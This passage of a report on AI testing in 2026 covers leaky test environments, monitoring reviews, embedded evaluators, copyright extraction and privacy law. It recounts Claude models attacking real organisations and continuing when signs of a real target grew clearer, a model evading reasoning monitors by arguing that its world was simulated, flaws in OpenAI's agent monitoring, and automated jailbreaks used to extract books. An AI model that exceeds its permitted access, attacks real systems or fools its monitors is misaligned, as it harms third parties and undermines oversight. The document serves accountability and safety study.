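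A small company can settle these questions before testing. The furniture retailer could decide that any leak of a customer's address will delay the launch, and leave the launch decision to a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the date. Anyone who overruled that manager would have to give reasons in writing. This would make warnings much harder to ignore, though it wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

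Staff also have to believe they can raise concerns safely. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

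OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, and Balesni denies leaking intellectual property.

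OpenAI has declined to discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. If they reach that conclusion, OpenAI will hear fewer warnings even if its account of the firings is accurate.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several internal bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models unless someone outside the company has verified their safety.

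## Outside testers in 2026: faulty test environments and a pilot review

Outsiders were testing OpenAI's models long before Florida's attorney general asked a court to require it. Outside testers usually have less reason than the developer to want a model launched on time. But in 2026 a fault in one testing firm's environment led models from at least two developers to attack real organisations. That year, reviewers with unusually deep access to OpenAI could also publish very little of what they learned.

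### Models that reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

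In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular and Anthropic were both at fault. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where the models could look, and neither company watched the runs closely enough to notice the open connection.

Anthropic's first count was also too low. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a batch that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

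That is reassuring, but a search can miss things, as the furniture retailer's automated judge did. The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also tested separate monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the known incidents. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model had written a persuasive case that its surroundings were simulated.

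Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because in their written reasoning the models mostly treated the targets as part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after concluding that its target was real. Researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts and varied the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target were made clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

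Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for some weeks the public had only the more comforting account. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic will let its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

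### One supplier's fault in several companies' results

OpenAI has disclosed a similar case from a test with Irregular. According to a column in SC Media, the environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same problem in one evaluation scenario. It has fixed the problem and notified the affected parties.

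This appears to conflict with Anthropic's July report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, though Irregular may be using "scenario" more broadly. Customers would need to know what Irregular means by the word to decide which of their old results to distrust.

A fault in a shared test environment can invalidate results even when it harms nobody. Suppose the furniture retailer and two of its rivals hire the same firm, which tests all three assistants in one mock shop, and a fault stops the planted reviews from reaching them. All three companies would get a clean result for prompt injection, and the results would seem to confirm one another, even though none of the assistants had encountered the attack.

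A faulty test environment can make a model look either less or more capable at hacking than it is. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target. If testers count such a run as a failure, they may underestimate the model, and its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. They might also overestimate a model that has unexpected internet access and finds help online.

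Developers will probably keep sharing suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that the field lacks technical standards for testing what those models can do. If one supplier makes a mistake, its customers have few other suppliers to check the result against.

The SC Media column proposes that suppliers keep a dated record of every run, so that customers can later find out whether a fault affected their results.

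| Record of each run | What a customer could learn from it later |
|---|---|
| Date and version of the test environment | Whether the run used the faulty version |
| Network access actually in force | Whether the model could reach the internet, whatever its instructions said |
| List of intended targets | Whether a fictional name matched a real organisation |
| Model version and safeguards | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
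| Systems shared with other customers | Whether a fault in someone else's test also affected this one |
| Reference number for the stored evidence | Where to find out what the model did |

The column also recommends two contract terms. The first would require the supplier to report any serious fault in an environment the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. The second would let the customer ask which of its past runs the fault had affected. Anthropic could answer much of that question itself because it had kept its transcripts. A small company would probably depend on the supplier's logs, which may no longer exist by the time it asks.

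None of these records would have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which had a different cause. OpenAI was running that test itself when its models left the test environment, so bringing tests in-house does not guarantee containment. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident during its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to analyse that incident separately.

### Tests with the safeguards off

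Anthropic's models kept their safety training in these tests but ran without the filters and monitoring that come with the released versions. This is normal for a test of hacking ability. A filter that blocks every attempt would hide what the model can do, which a developer needs to know to decide how strong the filter should be.

The results describe the model rather than the product. A model that can't complete an attack with its safeguards off is unlikely to complete it with them on, unless the product gives it better tools. But a successful attack with the safeguards off doesn't show that a customer could get the same result, because the safeguards might have stopped it. To make a claim about the product, a developer has to test the safeguards as well.

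Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. It later checked the three original incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of those models, would have blocked all three. The filters in Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked only two when the product was set to let the model act without asking permission.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had gone furthest. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always wrote beforehand that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the 30% may be a poor guide to what they would do to a real target. Before the incidents, the company had never run a hacking test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible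 to solve within its limits.

Testers can learn more when they get more than one version of a model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. Comparing the two versions can help testers tell whether a good result comes from the model itself or from the protections around it.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

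While Anthropic was searching its transcripts, OpenAI let two outside researchers examine how it monitors its own AI agents. Two OpenAI employees had already complained to executives about this monitoring. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. CNA reports that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

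The two researchers found several new flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them. The public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so the public has independent evidence of the flaws but not of the fixes. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover any flaws that affected other parts of the system. The obvious next step would be to invite the same two researchers back to repeat their attacks and try new ones. They would also have to assess a newer system, because their review covered the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it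 during their visit.

### Depth of access and freedom to publish

The terms of METR's work with OpenAI have varied widely between projects. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report, where they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. In the monitoring pilot, the reviewers saw OpenAI's code but had given up the right to disclose redactions on their own.

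Deep access is enough to repair the system, because OpenAI can act on a report that nobody else reads. But customers and regulators need to know what the reviewers found, and they have less reason to trust good findings if the company can suppress bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that reviewers would find a serious problem at 80% of careless companies and 20% of careful ones. If reviewers can publish freely and report no serious problem, the probability that the company is careless falls from 50% to 20%. If companies can suppress half of all bad findings, the absence of a reported problem lowers the probability only to 40%. If they can suppress all bad findings, it stays at 50%, regardless of how much access the reviewers had.

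Companies have reasons for secrecy, since they worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals and that details of an unrepaired flaw could help someone exploit it. Withholding those details until the flaw is repaired would address the second worry. A company loses very little by including a statement about redactions, and readers learn from it whether the missing passages matter.

Reviewers also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the investigators admitted this in their own report.

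### Embedded evaluators after September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them much as employees do. Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had come much closer to this arrangement than OpenAI had.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, which said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

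The agreement with METR, announced in October, is much stronger, at least on paper. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

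Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, while banks don't choose their regulators. Anthropic's other evaluators work on more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish.

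OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement that six companies signed in September. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

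| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
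| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule could easily deter someone like the two employees who complained about monitoring. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

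Apollo's terms are better on publication. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know where the gaps are, which the monitoring pilot did not guarantee.

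thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect its decisions to release models.

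## Copyright: testing outputs and checking training data

OpenAI's four embedded assessments deal with how its models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. None of them covers whether OpenAI had the right to copy the text it trained those models on.

Copyright raises two questions about a model: whether it reproduces protected text for its users, and whether its developer lawfully made the copies used for training. Testers can check for reproduction much as a red team would, by trying to get the model to output protected text. Chouldechova and colleagues list detecting memorised intellectual property as one use of red-teaming. The model's outputs can't settle whether the training copies were lawful, because that depends on where the developer got them and on what terms.

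### How to measure copied text

Copying is hard to count because the result depends on how closely the text must match. Requiring an exact match would miss a chapter the model reproduced with one comma changed. But if every shared phrase counted, a test would find copying between any two novels, because they always have some short phrases in common.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure between these extremes, called near-verbatim recall. A program compares the model's output with the book and finds every run of words that matches exactly. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words. Next it joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps are about the same length in both texts, and discards anything under 100 words. The recall is *m*/|*B*|,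 where *m* is the number of matching words left, excluding words in the gaps, and |*B*| is the number of words in the book.

Suppose a model's output shares three passages with a 50,000-word book, with 3,000, 1,500 and 60 matching words. The program drops the shortest passage, so the recall is 4,500/50,000, or 9%.

The 100-word minimum is strict, since earlier researchers accepted exact matches of about 38 words as evidence of memorisation. A model is extremely unlikely to produce 100 words of a particular novel by chance, so such a match is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. It doesn't show whether the developer's copy came from a licensed e-book, a pirated file or another source, such as a fan's website.

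The measure tends to undercount. It can miss passages the model reproduces out of order, and it ignores paraphrase. In one attempt on *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0%, although samples of its output followed the novel's opening scene and used its characters' names. Copyright can protect more than exact wording, so a score of zero doesn't mean the output is lawful.

### Four models and thirteen books

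Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that tries many variations of a request. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

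| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers in the book study used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They follow the advice in the paper on comparing attack success rates, which Cooper also co-wrote, and make no claim about which model carries the greater risk.

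Eleven of the thirteen books were under copyright in the United States. Claude produced more than 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two whose copyright has expired, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an earlier study found were heavily memorised by a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so the results are weak evidence of how much of an ordinary book a model retains.

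A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 is about 3,700. Either amount would probably concern a publisher.

As a control, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. All four models failed to continue it, which suggests that the method doesn't find copying where there is none. All four also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel. That result is harder to interpret because the book is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that AI developers have used for training. The models may have been trained on the book without retaining enough to repeat it, or they may not have been trained on it at all.

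A refusal is weak evidence too. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of *Harry Potter*'s first chapter, but that showed only that this procedure could get no further. The researchers then ran a more intensive search that started afresh at each chapter, and found that different starting points could bring out different memorised text. GPT-4.1's refusals were also inconsistent, so a single refusal could easily mislead a developer who tested only once.

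The researchers reported their findings to the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems after that time. All four models now have successors, so the percentages describe 2025 products. They still show that a commercial model's safeguards cannot be relied on to prevent it from reproducing memorised books.

### Whether a model contains a copy

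A developer could accept all of these results and still deny that its model *contains* a book, because the model stores numbers rather than text and produces text only when prompted. Two European courts considered this question a week apart in November 2025 and reached different answers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, composers and music publishers, brought the Munich case against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts word for word in response to simple requests. The court largely agreed and granted an injunction, damages and a right to information, but dismissed a separate claim about misattributed, altered lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

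The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI had therefore infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, did not protect OpenAI.

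OpenAI couldn't shift responsibility to its users either. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* quotes the court's reasons, which were that the requests were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' design. A developer might have a better defence when someone has made thousands of jailbreak attempts to get a text. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak, so their results are legally more awkward than Claude's, even though Claude's figure was higher.

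In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that, before the judge decided the case, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about both training and outputs. Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement, with the model as the allegedly infringing article. Secondary infringement covers importing or distributing an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy.

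In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. According to Adde (2026), she found on the evidence that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They apply different laws to different kinds of model, and the Munich court had lyrics that ChatGPT had produced, while Getty had abandoned its claims about outputs. An extraction test is most useful in this situation, because if testers could recover a photograph from another image model, an English court might well find that its weights contained a copy.

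Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, which could clarify how the law should be interpreted across the EU.

On 16 December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal* quotes the judge as calling the dispute "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She refused Stability permission to appeal her limited findings of trade mark infringement, as Popple and Acton (2026) report. Her order also records that the court had not ruled on the copyright claims Getty withdrew, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal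 secondary copyright infringement findings*. The appeal therefore won't decide whether a company may train a model in the UK on unlicensed photographs.

Getty's appeal could greatly reduce the value of output tests. Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If the Court of Appeal agrees, importing a model could be unlawful even if nobody can get it to reproduce any of the photographs it was trained on.

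### Bartz v Anthropic

The American case of *Bartz v Anthropic* shows that a test that finds no infringing text in a model's outputs may do little to protect its developer. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for copying their books. According to Judge William Alsup's order of 23 June 2025, Anthropic built its library mainly by downloading more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and by buying print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

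Alsup held that training the models was fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission, because training used the books for a very different purpose. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not, and he sent the claim over those copies to trial.

That claim did not rest on Claude's outputs, since the plaintiffs did not allege that it had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Alsup noted that Anthropic filtered the model's inputs and outputs. He assumed for the purposes of his ruling that the models retained compressed copies of the works, and he still held that training was fair use. A Munich judge might have found infringement from those retained copies alone.

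Anthropic settled before the trial, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. It covers far fewer works than the seven million pirated files, partly because the files included duplicates and partly because only books with a timely US copyright registration qualified. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 works, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled.

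Anthropic would have faced the same claim even if it had tested its models on all of those books before release and recovered no text from them, because the disputed copying took place when it downloaded the files. Someone reading the download logs could have found the problem in an afternoon. Buying the books afterwards wouldn't have removed the liability either, although Alsup said it might affect the damages.

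The settlement covers only past conduct and does not release claims over Claude's outputs. An author who received $3,000 could still sue if a later model reproduced her novel.

### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Few companies that rent a model can inspect its training data. Microsoft offers them a contract instead. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it will defend a customer against certain intellectual property claims over the output of its AI products, as long as the customer meets five conditions. Microsoft's Product Terms, in the wording of August 2026, require all of the following:

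1. While producing the disputed output, the customer did not disable, evade, disrupt or interfere with the product's content filters, the restrictions in its metaprompts, or its other safety systems. (A metaprompt is a standing instruction to the model.)
2. The customer does not modify, use or distribute the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe or misappropriate another party's proprietary rights.
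3. The customer has sufficient rights to use its input with the product, including any data it used to customise the model that produced the output.
4. The claim does not allege that the output, as used in commerce, violates a trade mark or related rights.
5. If the product has configurable metaprompts or other safety systems, the customer has implemented all of Microsoft's required mitigations in the offering that delivered the output.

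The fifth condition used to name Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, alongside any other eligible product with configurable controls. In August Microsoft removed the name and called the change a clarification, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). The condition applies even if the customer keeps the default settings. Customers of Copilots with fixed safety systems have nothing extra to do.

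Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* (in a version whose most recent rules date from May 2024) requires every Azure OpenAI customer to include a metaprompt telling the model to avoid infringing copyright. The customer must also test whether its own product outputs other people's content, using guided red-teaming, systematic measurement or an equivalent method. If the tests find significant ongoing reproduction, the customer must address it. The customer must keep a report of the results and mitigations and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

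Customers whose products generate open-ended text must also switch on two filters, one that blocks known protected text and one that blocks jailbreaks. For code, they may let the first filter label protected material instead of blocking it, but they must then comply with any licence it cites.

The list of required safeguards changes over time. SAMexpert reports that the page now has separate requirements for Azure OpenAI, Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, and that customers generally get six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service. A requirement for a new service can apply from the first day. A customer facing a claim may therefore need the version of the page that was in force when its product generated the disputed text.

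Suppose the furniture retailer uses its rented model to write buying guides, and a journalist finds two of her paragraphs in one of them. To get Microsoft's help, the retailer would have to produce its test report and show that its filters were on, but the report would not need to show a clean result. Microsoft sets no number of test prompts and no pass mark, and doesn't define "significant". Testing is a condition of the contract, and a customer can meet it with a statistically weak test.

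Berry (2025), in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft’s AI Services*, predicted that few customers would meet the conditions. None of them is unreasonable on its own, but a customer has to meet them all and be able to prove it later, perhaps after the engineer who set up the filters has left. The retailer should store the test report with the contract.

The commitment also leaves gaps. It excludes trade mark claims, the only part of Getty's case that succeeded. It covers claims over a customer's use or distribution of output, so it may not help a customer sued for importing a model that is itself an infringing copy. It also excludes output obtained by evading the filters, so testers who jailbreak the model should keep what they extract out of any published guide.

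### Licences, source records and opt-outs

The developer of the rented model has much more to check. For each source of training data, it needs to know whether it has permission to copy the material, whether a legal exception applies, or whether the copyright has expired.

A licence resolves only some of the copyright questions about training data. The developer still has to check that the seller owned the rights, that the licence allows training and not just, say, display on a website, and that it hasn't expired. Checking thousands of datasets by hand is slow, and "LG AI Research: red-teaming and data checks in one company" describes an automated system for tracing their licences.

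A useful source record would list each training file's web address or supplier, the date it was copied, the terms that applied on that date, and the models trained on it. If a court later rules against the use of one source, the developer can use these records to identify the affected models, which it might otherwise have to guess.

Opt-outs matter most in Europe, where the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. The file has no effect on copies of a publisher's articles on other sites. Publishers also change their opt-outs, so the developer should save a dated copy of each site's file when its crawler visits.

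The Munich ruling shows the limit of these records. Even if the developer had honoured every opt-out, the exception for text and data mining would not have covered lyrics that remained in the model. It would have needed an output test to find those lyrics.

### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, these developers have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. For models already on the EU market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Both duties apply even to free, open-source models.

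According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, the policy duty applies wherever the training took place. The drafters were evidently trying to avoid the difficulty Getty later faced in London, where its claim about training never reached judgment because the training had happened elsewhere.

The European Commission's template for the summary asks about public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. For crawled material, large developers have to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. A newspaper can use this list to see whether its site was a major source, but a novelist can't use it to check for her book. Another recital says that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, should check whether developers have met these duties but should not assess the training data work by work.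 A published summary is therefore evidence of disclosure, not official confirmation that the copies were lawful.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The code's copyright chapter contains five commitments. The right-hand column lists evidence that a careful buyer might ask for, which the code does not prescribe.

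| Commitment | Evidence a buyer might ask for |
|---|---|
| Write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out | The policy and the names of the staff responsible |
| When crawling, don't bypass paywalls, and exclude known piracy sites | Crawler logs and the list of excluded sites |
| Follow robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs | Dated copies of the opt-outs the crawler found |
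| Use safeguards against infringing output, and forbid infringing uses | Extraction tests on the model and the finished product |
| Name a contact for rightsholders and handle their complaints | A log of complaints and what the developer did about them |

Only one of the five commitments is about outputs. The commitments on sources deal with crawling the web and don't cover collections that a developer downloads whole or buys from a broker. Anthropic obtained its pirated books as ready-made collections. The general duty to comply with copyright law would still apply to such collections, but a developer could follow the crawling rules perfectly and still have a serious copyright problem with data it obtained another way.

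### What output filters can repair

When a test finds copied text, the quickest remedy is a filter that compares each answer with a store of copyrighted works and blocks close matches. A good filter can stop most verbatim copying without retraining the model. If the company tests the system before and after adding the filter, the results can support a claim that users are much less likely to receive a protected passage. Similar tests and filters can also detect and block memorised personal data.

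A filter can only detect works it has on file, and it may miss a loose paraphrase. If it is too strict, it will block fair quotations and books like *Frankenstein* that anyone may copy. The filter is part of the product around the model, so if a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

A filter also doesn't remove anything from the model. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter could help with the first part of the order but not the second. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests combining filters, licences and retraining for future versions.

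A licence can make future copying lawful, and the developer can train a new model without the work, but neither changes how the developer got the original file. If the file came from a pirate library, the download remains an infringement even if the developer deletes the file and compensates the author.

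## Personal data: testing for leaks and meeting privacy law

As with copyright, the questions about personal data are whether a model repeats them and whether its developer was entitled to use them. In Europe, whether a model repeats personal data can also determine whether privacy law applies to the model itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a developer can show that its model is anonymous, it doesn't have to treat the model as personal data, although the law still covers the training files and customers' conversations.

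### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent use of the GDPR across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because a model's parameters, though only numbers, may have "absorbed" details about people that someone can extract. A model made to imitate one person's voice can't be anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case whether models with no such purpose are anonymous.

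The test requires two likelihoods to be insignificant for every person whose data was used in training: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information an attacker could combine with the model's answers.

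This is stricter than requiring a low average leak rate. A model that readily gives out one customer's phone number and nobody else's would have a tiny average rate but still fail. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same results. Euronews (2024) quotes Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a digital rights group, who called the approach to anonymity plausible in theory but unrealistic, and warned that so much national discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

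The EDPB suggests structured tests of a model's resistance to several attacks. An attacker might try to make the model repeat training text or reveal other stored data, or to reconstruct training records from the model. An attacker might also try to infer a missing fact about someone, or find out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. Output filters also help less with a downloadable model.

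Passing these tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried, as the EDPB says and as the arithmetic of clean results would suggest. The developer therefore also needs records of how it built the model. Ideally, these would include:

- any assessment of the risks to people's privacy, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer;
- the threat model, the risk assessment, and the measures taken for each source of training data, with relevant web addresses;
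- the measures taken throughout the model's life to keep personal data out or check that none remained;
- evidence of the model's theoretical resistance to attack, including the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters;
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the developer told the companies that use the model about the remaining risks.

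A red team's threat model can become evidence in a legal investigation. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

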